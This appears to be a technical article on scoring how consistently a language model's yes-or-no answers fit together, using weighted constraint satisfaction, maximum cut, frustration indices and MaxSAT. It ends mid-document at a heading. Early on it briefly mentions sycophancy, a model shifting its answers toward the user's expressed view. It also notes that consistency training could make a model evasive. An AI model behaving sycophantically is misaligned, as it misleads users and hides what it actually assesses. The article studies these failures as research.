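# Measuring internal consistency of a language model's answers as constraint satisfaction

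## What it means for a model's answers to conflict

A language model's answers are internally consistent when they can all be true together. A model can give answers that each look sound but can't all be true. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Language Models with Rationality*, using a multiple-choice question about whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. When they put the two options to a model separately, it accepted both, with more confidence for the spider.

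One way to measure such conflicts uses constraint satisfaction, the area of computer science that studies how to assign values to variables when constraints limit which values can go together. Here the variables are statements, the values are the model's verdicts (accepted or rejected), and the constraints specify which statements support or exclude each other.

Conflicts can arise because a model answers each prompt separately. The prompt and the model's fixed parameters determine the probability of each possible answer, and an answer from another conversation has no effect unless someone copies it into the prompt. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that training doesn't directly correct for this. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the sum of log p(y | x) over pairs of a question x and a good answer y. Reinforcement learning samples an answer and rewards it based only on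 that question and answer. Neither objective has a term that compares answers to different questions. Consistency may still emerge if the training data are broad enough, but it isn't guaranteed. Pres, Li and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a model's answer shifts towards whatever view the user has expressed. Each conversation may look reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when someone compares two of them.

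### What counts as a belief

We need a rule for identifying a model's verdict before we can say that two of its answers conflict. Kassner and colleagues ask the model whether a statement is true, and count a "yes" as belief in that statement. They call this belief rather than knowledge because the verdict may be wrong. This definition doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs in any fuller sense, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that it does.

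Earlier work set stricter requirements for belief. According to *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), a system that believes eagles are birds should also say so when the question is reworded, and should get the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) turned similar requirements into tests. Models of about 100 million parameters, tiny by present standards, scored under 70% on consistency across paraphrases. These requirements are sensible, but they are awkward as a definition of belief when the aim is to measure consistency. If a belief had to fit its implications to count as one, contradictory answers would not count as beliefs, and there would be no inconsistency between beliefs to measure. The yes-or-no definition avoids this problem.

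There are two other common ways to read a verdict, and the first uses probabilities. A researcher can ask the model to state a probability, or look at how much probability it gives to "yes" and to "no" as the next word. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about the same unknown fact and estimated a single degree of belief from the responses. One stated probability had over 90% of that estimate's predictive power in the best models, but was a much poorer guide in weak ones.

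The other reading is based on the model's internal activations. Researchers train a "truth probe", a simple classifier that uses these activations to sort true sentences from false ones. *Believe It or Not* (2025) explains that this is useful because training might lead a model to act as if a statement were true while still representing it internally as different from known truths. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A probe that tracks coherence would be a poor independent check on whether a model's beliefs cohere.

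The readings can also give different results. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) had models judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and traced the verdict from the internal states to the printed answer. Most of the information was still present in the margin between the model's scores for YES and NO, but was lost when that margin was turned into an answer. So two printed answers may conflict because of where the cutoff between yes and no falls, even when the underlying scores are informative.

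### Accuracy and three kinds of agreement

Researchers use "consistency" to mean several different things. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly agreed definition, and some definitions that contradicted each other. Four properties in particular need to be distinguished.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are true. The model in *BeliefBank* answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills. Anyone who knows that swallows don't have gills can tell this answer is wrong without seeing the model's other answers.

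Repeated samples agree when a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question in the same wording. A model that answers the question about gills "yes" seven times and "no" three times disagrees with itself. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the share of tasks that an AI agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points over ten runs, depending on the configuration, and the variation persisted even at temperature zero, the lowest setting. Variation can be far larger in open-ended work. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly pick out the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments. On a scale from 0 (all the themes recur in the next run) to 1 (none do), the average change was 0.765. It fell to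 0.104 when the system drew on a stored list of categories. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi don't claim that the steadier summaries were better, since a system can repeat the same wrong answer.

Agreement across rewordings concerns one question in several forms. "Do swallows have gills?" and "Are there gills on a swallow?" should get the same verdict. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, propose a related measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3. They leave the question as it is and put a neutral sentence in front of it, so strictly speaking the surroundings change and the wording doesn't. An arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for instance, gets an opening remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They sample 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and compute

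C3 = 1 − D,

where D is the distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Because C3 compares distributions, a model that says "yes" half the time under both conditions gets a perfect score, although it disagrees with itself constantly from one sample to the next.

Stable answers tend to be right more often. Wu and colleagues report how often a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 16 models, C3 reached 0.917 on simple arithmetic problems, compared with 0.861 for repeated sampling and 0.841 for paraphrases. On high-school statistics questions, C3 reached only 0.597, so stability was little better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

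Logical fit is whether a model's answers about different statements, not just rewordings of one statement, can all be true together. A model might accept both "a swallow is a bird" and "a swallow has gills" in every sample and every phrasing, even though they can't both be true. Constraints are meant to capture this fit, which is separate from accuracy: answers can fit together and still be false, and mostly accurate answers can still conflict. One example uses four statements about swallows and four rules: nothing is both a bird and a fish, every fish has gills, every bird has feathers, and no bird has gills.

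| Statement | In fact | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swallow is a bird | true | rejects | accepts |
| A swallow is a fish | false | accepts | rejects |
| A swallow has gills | false | accepts | accepts |
| A swallow has feathers | true | rejects | accepts |

Model A's answers are all wrong, but they break no rule because they consistently describe a fish. Model B gets three out of four right, but its answers contradict each other because they describe a bird with gills.

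If the rules are true, a set of entirely true answers can't break any of them, so a broken rule proves that at least one answer is false. The rule alone can't show which one, such as whether Model B's mistake lies in "bird" or in "gills". The absence of broken rules doesn't prove that the answers are true. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) gives this caution about its own method for making answers about a statement and its negation consistent. Pres and colleagues also note that training for consistency alone could produce a model that avoids contradictions by not saying anything that might conflict.

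### Statements, constraints and weights

A constraint is a condition on a model's verdicts for two or more statements. The simplest kind is a positive constraint, which is satisfied when the model accepts both statements or rejects both. Two wordings of the same claim have a positive constraint between them, so agreement across rewordings is a special case of constraint satisfaction. A negative constraint is satisfied when the model accepts one statement and rejects the other, as it should with "a swallow is a fish" and "a swallow is not a fish".

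Many ordinary connections hold in only one direction. Kassner and colleagues use the rule that if something is a dog, it has a tail. A model breaks this rule if it accepts "a poodle is a dog" and rejects "a poodle has a tail". It doesn't break the rule by accepting that a cat has a tail, or by rejecting both statements about some other animal. "Bird" and "fish" exclude each other, but a negative constraint between them would be too strong because it would require every animal to be one or the other, and a poodle is neither. *BeliefBank* instead uses two one-way rules, from "bird" to "not a fish" and from "fish" to "not a bird".

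Constraints also differ in how much they should count. Some dogs have no tail, but nothing is both a bird and a fish. In the examples from *BeliefBank*, the tail rule has a weight of 0.8 and the bird and fish rules have a weight of 1.0. A model that says a poodle has no tail is therefore penalized less than one that says a swallow is both a bird and a fish. These weights are separate from the model's confidence in a single answer, which *BeliefBank* also records as a number (0.9, say, for "a poodle is a dog"). One natural score for a whole set of answers is the total weight of the constraints that the verdicts satisfy, divided by the total weight of all the constraints.

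Faults in its inputs make the score less reliable. Under a false rule, such as "if it is a bird, it can fly", true answers about penguins would count as a contradiction. And if a verdict changes from one sample to the next, a conflict may appear in some runs but not others.

### Conflicts in recent models

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests how consistently recent models answer logically related questions. It uses templates to build 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. In one family, the base question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version restates the rule as "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Another version asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.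 A third asks whether the ground is not wet, which changes the correct answer to "no". The fourth changes only the phrasing and serves as a control.

The families fall into seven categories of 50 each. The table gives the percentage that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handled consistently in April 2026, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Category | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation ("it is not the case that it is not true that…") | 50 | 94 |
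| Conditional fallacies (a dog is a mammal, this is a mammal, so is it a dog?) | 84 | 98 |
| Propositional logic (if–then reasoning) | 86 | 100 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92 | 20 |
| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| De Morgan's laws (negating "and" and "or") | 100 | 100 |
| Inference in several steps | 100 | 100 |
| All families | 86.6 | 86.6 |

These figures mix accuracy with agreement. Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if all five answers match the correct labels, so five wrong answers that agreed with each other would still fail. This matters little for the results with reasoning off. GPT-5.4 got about 4 of the 350 base questions wrong (98.9% accuracy), but about 47 families failed, so nearly all the failures must combine a right answer to the base question with a wrong answer to a reformulation of it. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was equally accurate on the base questions but only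 60.3% consistent, which testing the base questions alone would not have shown.

The difference between a gap and a contradiction matters a great deal for interpreting the collapse on quantifiers. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, wrongly every time, and each of the 40 failed families contains at least one such answer. A "yes" beside a "cannot be determined" is more a gap in the answers than a contradiction between them. The 50% for nested negation should also be read with some caution. With 50 families, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, and some of the questions stack three negations, which many people would misread. A wrong answer there may come from miscounting the "nots" and have little to do with what the model accepts about cats and mammals.

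Newer models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", each in a separate prompt. When the model answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer to the negated question only 48.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 60.3%. Otherwise they repeated the answer, in effect saying that Madrid both is and is not the capital. Models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident in the original answer. In the open models whose internals they examined, Yoon and colleagues found that negation works largely by suppressing the original answer, and fails when the suppression is too weak. A repeated "Madrid" therefore looks more like a failure to process the question than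 acceptance of two incompatible statements, although the answers contradict each other either way.

By contrast, Smolin and Wilder found the most capable models largely coherent. Their prompts covered screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. Weaker models often changed their decisions when a prompt framed the same choice as a bet instead of a probability threshold, and the strongest models mostly didn't. But all 16 prompts in a case depend on the same yes-or-no unknown, such as whether one player is the werewolf. A model could do well on them and still give answers about that player that conflict with its answers about the other players.

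## The share of satisfied weight

Dividing satisfied weight by total weight is an idea from philosophy and cognitive science that predates language models. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) wanted to define "coherence" exactly, since philosophers had long used the word without defining it. Their definition covers scientific hypotheses, ethical principles, plans and the parts of an image. It applies just as well to statements that a model accepts or rejects.

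### The coherence problem

A coherence problem has a finite set E of elements and a set C of constraints, each of which links two elements. Positive constraints (C+) come from relations such as explanation and entailment, and negative constraints (C−) from contradiction or competition. Each constraint has a weight w. A solution splits E into a set A of accepted elements and a set R of rejected ones. The split satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements in the same set, and a negative one if it separates them.

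W is the total weight of the constraints that the split satisfies, and the problem is to find the split with the largest W. Thagard and Verbeurgt treat the two conditions as aims rather than strict requirements, because sometimes no split can satisfy every constraint.

When the elements are a model's answers, the split already exists, because the model has said yes to some statements and no to others. The researcher only has to compute W for that split, and can then compare it with W for the best possible split.

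An example uses three statements about an animal called Pip: a, "Pip is a penguin"; b, "Pip is a bird"; and c, "Pip can fly". Penguins are birds, so a and b have a positive constraint of weight 4. Most birds fly, so b and c have a weaker positive constraint of weight 2. Penguins don't fly, so a and c have a negative constraint of weight 3. The total weight W* is 9. There are eight ways to answer yes or no to three statements, but W depends only on which statements get the same answer, so there are four cases.

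| Statements with the same verdict | a–b (4) | b–c (2) | a–c (3) | W | W/W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6/9 |
| a and b, against c | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7/9 |
| b and c, against a | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5/9 |
| a and c, against b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No split reaches 9, because if a and b get the same verdict, and b and c get the same verdict, then a and c do too, which violates the negative constraint.

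### What the two ratios measure

W grows with the number of constraints, so it can't be used to compare problems of different sizes. Thagard and Verbeurgt consider two ratios that correct for this. They say the ideal measure is W/W_opt, where W_opt is the weight of the best split, but W_opt is usually unknown. The other ratio, W/W*, needs only the constraints and the answers. For a fixed set of constraints, a higher W/W* always means a result closer to the best one. If some split satisfies every constraint, W_opt equals W* and the two ratios are the same.

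A model that accepts all three statements about Pip scores 6/9 on one ratio and 6/7 on the other. A simple identity connects them:

W/W* = (W/W_opt) × (W_opt/W*), or 6/9 = 6/7 × 7/9.

The left side scores the answers against the total weight of the constraints. W_opt/W* depends only on the constraints and measures how much conflict is built into them. Here it shows that any model's answers must leave at least 2/9 of the weight unsatisfied. W/W_opt measures avoidable conflict, or how far the answers fall short of the best that the constraints allow. The unsatisfied weight divides in the same way. Accepting everything loses 3 units, of which 2 are unavoidable, and rejecting "Pip can fly" would recover the other 1.

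The distinction matters when comparing scores across topics. Two models tested on the same constraints have the same W_opt, so both ratios rank them in the same order. Across topics, W/W* alone can't distinguish a model that scores 7/9 on the penguin statements, which is the best possible score, from one that scores 7/9 on conflict-free constraints, where it could have satisfied all the weight.

The true answers in this example (a penguin, a bird, unable to fly) score 7/9 instead of 1 because the constraint between "bird" and "can fly" treats every flightless bird as a conflict. It also treats every flying animal that isn't a bird as a conflict, but one-way rules avoid this second problem.

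A score for part of a set of answers, such as everything a model accepts about birds, would be useful, but W/W* and W/W_opt both rate a whole split. Thagard and Verbeurgt wanted a similar score to express in numbers the judgment that Darwin's theory is more coherent than creationism, and they found that W/W* gives no way to do this. Scoring a subset is difficult because how well a statement fits depends on its competitors, including those outside the subset. Suppose someone scores only b and c for a model that accepts all three statements. The one constraint between them is satisfied, so the score is 2/2. But the score is perfect only because it leaves out "Pip is a penguin", which competes with "Pip can fly". The best split of the whole set rejects "Pip can fly".

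### Chance, constant answers and mirror images

Random answers satisfy half the total weight on average, so a score of 6/9 doesn't mean that the answers are two-thirds of the way to full consistency. If a coin toss decides each verdict, any two statements get the same verdict half the time. The verdicts therefore satisfy each constraint, positive or negative, with probability one half, and the average W is W*/2. The four cases in the table are equally likely under coin tosses, and their average W is (6 + 7 + 5 + 0)/4 = 4.5, half of 9. The best split satisfies at least the average weight, so W_opt/W* is never below one half.

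Chance scores also vary widely when there are few constraints. Coin tosses score 6/9 or better half the time in the penguin example, so a single score of 6/9 there is almost no evidence of consistency. For m constraints of equal weight, each on a different pair of statements, the standard deviation of the chance score is 1/(2√m). That is 5 percentage points for 100 constraints and 2.5 for 400, so a score of 0.67 would be far above chance in either case.

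Constant answers are a more serious problem because they can score well no matter how many constraints there are. A model that accepts everything or rejects everything satisfies all the positive constraints and none of the negative ones, so it scores the positive share of the total weight. On the penguin statements, that is 6/9. If 90% of the weight is positive, a model that answers "no" to every question scores 0.9 without showing any understanding of how the statements relate. A reported W/W* is therefore hard to interpret without the positive share.

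A researcher can lower this baseline by adding negations. Suppose we add "Pip can't fly" to the example and link it to "Pip can fly" with a negative constraint of weight 3. The total weight rises to 12, so constant answers now score 6/12, no better than coin tosses. The best answers score 10/12.

W also has a deeper symmetry that negations don't remove. Reversing every verdict leaves W unchanged, because statements that had the same verdict still do, and statements that had different verdicts still differ. The best split of the original example accepts a and b and rejects c. The reverse split accepts that Pip can fly and denies that Pip is a penguin or a bird, and it also scores 7/9. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) prove this simple result in *Chapter 6 - Coherence*, from an online textbook on cognitive modelling, and show why it is strange in a theory of human belief. On such a theory, someone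 who reversed all their beliefs at once, including the belief that the Moon isn't made of cheese, would be exactly as coherent as before.

In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, van Rooij and Wright use this point to object that if coherence alone justified beliefs, people would be as justified in believing any statement as in believing its opposite. Thagard and Verbeurgt's answer is to favor accepting some statements from the start, rather than rely on coherence alone.

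### Giving priority to evidence

Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish three kinds of coherence problem. A pure problem favours no element over another, as in the penguin example so far. A foundational problem favours some elements and requires that they be accepted. A discriminating problem also favours some elements, but a solution may reject them if they fit badly with the rest. Explanatory coherence, Thagard's theory of how people choose between hypotheses, is discriminating because it favours the results of observation and experiment without guaranteeing that they are accepted.

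Blokpoel and van Rooij turn these descriptions into formulas. Let D be the set of favoured statements. In the foundational version, the split must accept every statement in D and otherwise maximise W as before. If someone has established that Pip is a penguin, a belongs to D. This rules out both the split that rejects everything and the mirror image of the best split. The only remaining split with a weight of 7 accepts a and b and rejects c.

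In the discriminating version, each statement d in D has its own weight w(d), which counts towards the total if the statement is accepted:

total = W + the sum of w(d) over the accepted statements in D.

Suppose "Pip is a penguin" has an evidence weight of 2, and a doubtful report of Pip flying gives "Pip can fly" a weight of 0.5. Accepting a and b while rejecting c gives a total of 7 + 2 = 9. Accepting all three gives 6 + 2.5 = 8.5, so the best solution rejects "Pip can fly" despite the report. If better evidence raises the weight of "Pip can fly" to 2, accepting all three gives 10 and becomes the best solution, even though it violates the constraint between "penguin" and "can fly".

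Either version breaks the symmetry only for statements that a chain of constraints connects to something in D. Reversing every verdict in an unconnected group still leaves the score unchanged. For example, a fact about penguins does not help settle an unconnected set of answers about kidney disease. The evidence weights must also come from a source other than the coherence score, such as observations or a person who has checked some of the statements. Whether a coherent set built around true evidence is likely to be true is a separate question.

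### Maximum cut and frustration

The coherence problem is closely related to maximum cut, a standard problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The goal in maximum cut is to divide the points into two groups so that the lines between the groups have the greatest total weight.

To see the connection, start with all the statements on the same side. This satisfies every positive constraint and no negative one, so W equals the total positive weight, W+. Now move some statements to the other side. Each negative constraint that runs between the two sides adds its weight to W, and each positive constraint that does so takes its weight away. Constraints within a side are unaffected. So for any split,

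W = W+ + (negative weight cut − positive weight cut).

Separating c from a and b cuts the negative constraint of weight 3 and the positive one of weight 2. The result is 6 + (3 − 2) = 7, as in the table.

*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) uses the quantity in brackets, the cut coherence, as the coherence of a split. Huntsman's coherence graphs have weights from −1 to 1, and *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) tests whether language models can build such graphs from text. Since W+ is the same for every split, the split with the highest cut coherence also has the highest W. But the two scores can give very different percentages of the best possible. Accepting all three penguin statements cuts nothing, so its cut coherence is 0 out of a possible 1, while its W is 6 out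 of a possible 7. A reader who sees a percentage of the best coherence therefore needs to know which quantity it refers to.

The weight that no split can satisfy, W* − W_opt, is known as the frustration index in research on networks of friends and enemies. These networks represent friendship as a positive line and hostility as a negative one. A network is balanced if it divides into two camps (one may be empty), with only friendship inside each camp and only hostility between them. The frustration index is the smallest number of lines that must be removed to make the network balanced. Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural balance in complex networks* that it is also the smallest number of lines that don't fit when the points are coloured in two colours. A positive line fits if its ends have the same colour, and a negative line fits if they differ. These are Thagard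 and Verbeurgt's conditions with colours in place of verdicts.

With equal weights of 1, W* − W_opt is therefore exactly the frustration index. With unequal weights, it is the weighted frustration index, the least total weight of constraints that must be removed so that the rest can all be satisfied together. In the penguin example, this means removing the constraint between "bird" and "can fly", which has weight 2. The index depends only on the constraints, so it is the same for every model tested on them. W* − W, the weight that a model's answers fail to satisfy, varies between models.

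Unavoidable conflict comes from closed loops with an odd number of negative lines, because a network is balanced if and only if every closed loop has an even number. The loop through a, b and c has one negative line, so its constraints can't all be satisfied. To check whether a whole network's constraints can be, we accept one statement in each connected group and follow the constraints outwards, giving each new statement the verdict that its constraint requires. If no statement is ever required to have two different verdicts, W_opt equals W*. *Learning structural balance of graphs from quantum spectral features* (2026) notes that the work for this check grows only in proportion to the size of the network, whereas finding the index when it isn't zero is much harder.

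Vaccario and colleagues describe a rescaled version of the index L, 1 − 2L/m, where m is the number of lines. It runs from 0 to 1 because L can't exceed m/2. A similar rescaling of the satisfied share, 2W/W* − 1, puts random verdicts at 0 and full satisfaction at 1. Accepting all three penguin statements then scores 1/3 instead of 6/9, and the best split scores 5/9 instead of 7/9, which gives a fairer impression of both.

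Other measures of balance can give quite different results. One of the oldest, the share of triangles that are balanced, is 0 for the penguin network because its only triangle is unbalanced, even though two of the three constraints can be satisfied together. Vaccario and colleagues also warn that the frustration index can be the same for a sharp local tension and a weak one spread across the network. Similarly, W/W* can be 0.9 whether the broken constraints all concern one topic or are scattered over many.

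### Finding the best achievable weight

Computing W takes one pass through the constraints, but computing W_opt requires a search. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe five methods. The most direct is to try every split and keep the best. This is exact, and easy for a dozen statements, which have 4,096 possible splits. The number doubles with each added statement, so 100 statements have about 1.27 × 10^30.

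A much faster method takes the statements one at a time and accepts or rejects each, choosing the verdict that satisfies more weight given the verdicts so far. If there is a tie, it rejects the statement. The result depends on the order because the method never revises a verdict. In the order c, a, b, it rejects "Pip can fly", accepts "Pip is a penguin" and "Pip is a bird", and reaches the best weight of 7. In the order b, c, a, it rejects all three and reaches only 6.

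The greedy method starts with random verdicts, calculates how much reversing each one would change W, and reverses the one that increases W the most. It repeats this until no single reversal would increase W. In the penguin example, it reaches W = 7 from any starting point. If it starts with everything accepted, reversing c would raise W by 1, while reversing a would lower it by 1 and reversing b would lower it by 6, so it reverses c.

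The greedy method can get stuck when the only improvement requires several changes at once. Suppose a model accepts "Pip is alive", "Pip is living", "Pip is dead" and "Pip has died". A positive constraint of weight 5 links the two statements about being alive, and another links the two about being dead. Two negative constraints of weight 3 link "alive" with "dead" and "living" with "has died". Accepting all four statements satisfies 10 of the total weight of 16. Reversing any one verdict loses 5 and gains 3, so the method stops, even though reversing both statements about death would satisfy all 16. Random restarts help, but they don't guarantee the best set of verdicts.

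The connectionist method, from which Thagard and Verbeurgt derived their definition, uses a small neural network. Each statement is a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. Positive constraints become excitatory links, which push the activations of two units in the same direction, and negative constraints become inhibitory links, which push them apart. All the units start with the same small activation, such as 0.01, and the network updates them together until they stop changing. A statement is accepted if its unit ends above a threshold, usually 0. In the penguin example, the first input to "Pip can fly" is negative because the inhibitory link from "penguin" (3) outweighs the excitatory link from "bird" (2). The first inputs to the other two statements are positive.

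The network tends to increase a quantity called goodness-of-fit or harmony, which is the sum over linked units of the link's weight times the two activations. When all activations are 1 or −1 and each link counts once, harmony equals 2W − W*, so maximising harmony also maximises W. The network may still settle on a split that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, or it may never settle. In practice, Thagard and Verbeurgt had good results. ECHO, Thagard's program for explanatory coherence, settled in fewer than 200 rounds of updating on every network they had tried, including cases from the history of science and law with more than 150 propositions.

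The fifth method is efficient and guaranteed to get within about 12% of W_opt. Goemans and Williamson proved this guarantee for the maximum cut problem in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995), and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that it also holds for coherence. Each accepted statement has y = 1 and each rejected one has y = −1. A positive constraint between statements i and j then contributes w(1 + y_i y_j)/2 to W, and a negative one contributes w(1 − y_i y_j)/2. The method replaces each y with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction, and each product y_i y_j with the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. This relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently to any desired precision. Its best value is at least W_opt, because the original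 verdicts are still allowed as arrows pointing in two opposite directions.

To turn the arrows back into verdicts, the method cuts the space with a random plane through the origin, then gives one verdict to all the arrows on one side and the other verdict to the rest. The plane separates two arrows with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. This is also the probability that a negative constraint between them is satisfied, while the relaxed problem gives that constraint a credit of (1 − cos θ)/2. The probability is always at least 0.87856 times the credit, and the ratio is lowest at an angle of about 134 degrees. The same bound holds for positive constraints, with θ replaced by π − θ. Summing over the constraints therefore gives an average W, over random planes, of at least 0.878 times W_opt.

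For the penguin statements, the best arrows lie in a plane, with "bird" about 26 degrees from "penguin" and "can fly" about 144 degrees from "penguin" on the same side. The relaxed value is 7.04, slightly more than the true best of 7. A random cut finds the best split about 65% of the time and averages 6.5, or 93% of W_opt. A computer can make many cuts and keep the best, so it would almost certainly find 7 within a few tries.

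The relaxed value is never less than W_opt, so dividing W by it gives a lower bound on W/W_opt. For a model that accepts everything, the bound is 6/7.04 = 0.852, and the actual ratio is 0.857. The greedy and connectionist methods give no such bound. If they miss the best split, they underestimate W_opt, which makes the constraints look more conflicted and the model's answers look closer to optimal than they are.

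### How hard the problem is

Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the coherence problem is NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of statements, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof uses maximum cut, a graph problem already known to be NP-hard. Any maximum cut problem becomes a coherence problem if every line in the graph is treated as a negative constraint, so a fast method for coherence would also solve maximum cut quickly.

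For a long time it was unclear whether an efficient method could beat the 0.878 guarantee. The best limit proved without extra assumptions was 16/17, or about 0.941, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) describes a 2007 theorem that put the limit at 0.878, but only if the Unique Games Conjecture was true. This conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, states that a certain kind of constraint problem is hard to solve even approximately.

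In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture. Its full statement has been formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). The release also includes a direct proof that beating Goemans and Williamson's ratio for maximum cut is NP-hard (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture also makes it NP-hard to improve even slightly on semidefinite programming for many other optimisation problems. Because maximum cut is a special case of the coherence problem, 0.878 is now known to be the best guarantee an efficient method can offer for coherence too, unless P = NP.

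These results are about the worst case, and actual sets of constraints are often much easier. Goemans and Williamson's method usually came within 4% of the best cut in their preliminary tests on random graphs. Vaccario and colleagues report that exact methods have computed the frustration index for networks with up to 100,000 links. An exact solver may well be able to handle a few hundred answers with a few thousand constraints, in which case there is no need to approximate W_opt.

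A researcher can use an approximate W_opt to measure how much a model's answers conflict, but approximation is more of a concern when the aim is to replace those answers with better ones, because the verdicts themselves then matter. Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that a split with nearly the best weight can have very different verdicts from the best split, and that no efficient method can guarantee to get all but a fixed number of verdicts right, again unless P = NP. In the penguin example, rejecting everything earns 6/7 of the best weight but gets two of the three verdicts wrong.

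### Van Rooij and Wright's objection

Thagard and Verbeurgt offered their definition partly as an account of how people think, and van Rooij and Wright argue that the difficulty of maximising coherence undermines this account. If people can't solve every coherence problem in a reasonable time, then either human reasoning doesn't maximise coherence in general, or the problems people meet have some special property that makes them easy, which the theory needs to identify.

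Thagard and Verbeurgt instead suggest that people maximise coherence by approximate methods. Van Rooij and Wright reply that this confuses explaining how people achieve something with attempting to achieve it. An approximate method gives a different result from true maximisation on at least some problems, and on those problems people can't both follow the method and maximise coherence.

The 2012 reply by Thagard that Blokpoel and van Rooij list is to another critic, Elijah Millgram, who had accused the theory of confusing maximum coherence with approximate truth. But Thagard and Verbeurgt's experiments provide the start of a response. On the examples they tried, the connectionist and semidefinite methods gave equivalent results apart from ties, which suggests that realistic problems may be easier than the worst case. Some kinds of problem are known to be easy. For example, Goemans and Williamson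 mention that maximum cut has an efficient exact solution for planar graphs, which can be drawn without any lines crossing. It would still need to be shown that people's beliefs form planar networks, and agreement on a limited set of examples doesn't identify the property that van Rooij and Wright ask for.

The objection is much weaker against W/W* as a measurement. Someone who scores a language model's answers doesn't have to assume that the model maximises W, or that it represents the constraints at all, just as a teacher can mark an essay for contradictions without a theory of how the student wrote it. The objection would apply to the stronger claim that a model gives coherent answers because it carries out an approximate version of this search, which a high score alone can't establish.

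## One-way rules, fixed rules and unanswered questions

Two-way constraints can penalise correct answers when a rule holds in only one direction, as "if Pip is a penguin, Pip is a bird" does. If Pip is a sparrow, the correct answers are that Pip isn't a penguin, is a bird and can fly. Under the two-way constraints used so far, these answers satisfy only 5/9 of the weight, because they break the constraint of weight 4 between "penguin" and "bird". Accepting all three statements would be wrong for any animal, yet it satisfies 6/9.

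### Rules as clauses

One-way rules avoid this problem, and a researcher can write each of them as a clause, a list of statements or negated statements joined by "or". "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B", which is false in exactly one case, when A is true and B is false. The penguin example then looks like this:

| Rule | Clause | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| If Pip is a penguin, Pip is a bird | not penguin, or bird | 4 |
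| If Pip is a bird, Pip can fly | not bird, or can fly | 2 |
| If Pip is a penguin, Pip can't fly | not penguin, or can't fly | 3 |

The true answers about a sparrow now satisfy all 9 units. So do the true answers about a bat, which can fly but isn't a bird.

Choosing verdicts that satisfy the greatest total weight of clauses is called weighted maximum satisfiability, or weighted MaxSAT. It extends the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies every clause. MaxSAT is NP-hard, like the coherence problem, although *MaxSAT, Hard and Soft Constraints* (Li and Manyà, 2021) describes very active work on adapting SAT techniques to it. Small cases are easy in practice, and Huntsman and Thomas found that exact solutions were always feasible at the sizes they studied, up to 23 statements.

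Two-way constraints can be written in this format as pairs of clauses. A positive constraint between v and w becomes "not v, or w" and "v, or not w", and a negative one becomes "v, or w" and "not v, or not w". If both clauses in a pair get the constraint's full weight, a broken constraint breaks exactly one of them, so the best verdicts stay the same. The satisfied share changes, however, because every verdict satisfies at least one clause of each pair. Accepting all three statements about Pip scored 6/9 under the two-way constraints, but it scores 15/18 when they are written as clauses. Shares from two studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers wrote their constraints in the same form.

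### Hard and soft clauses

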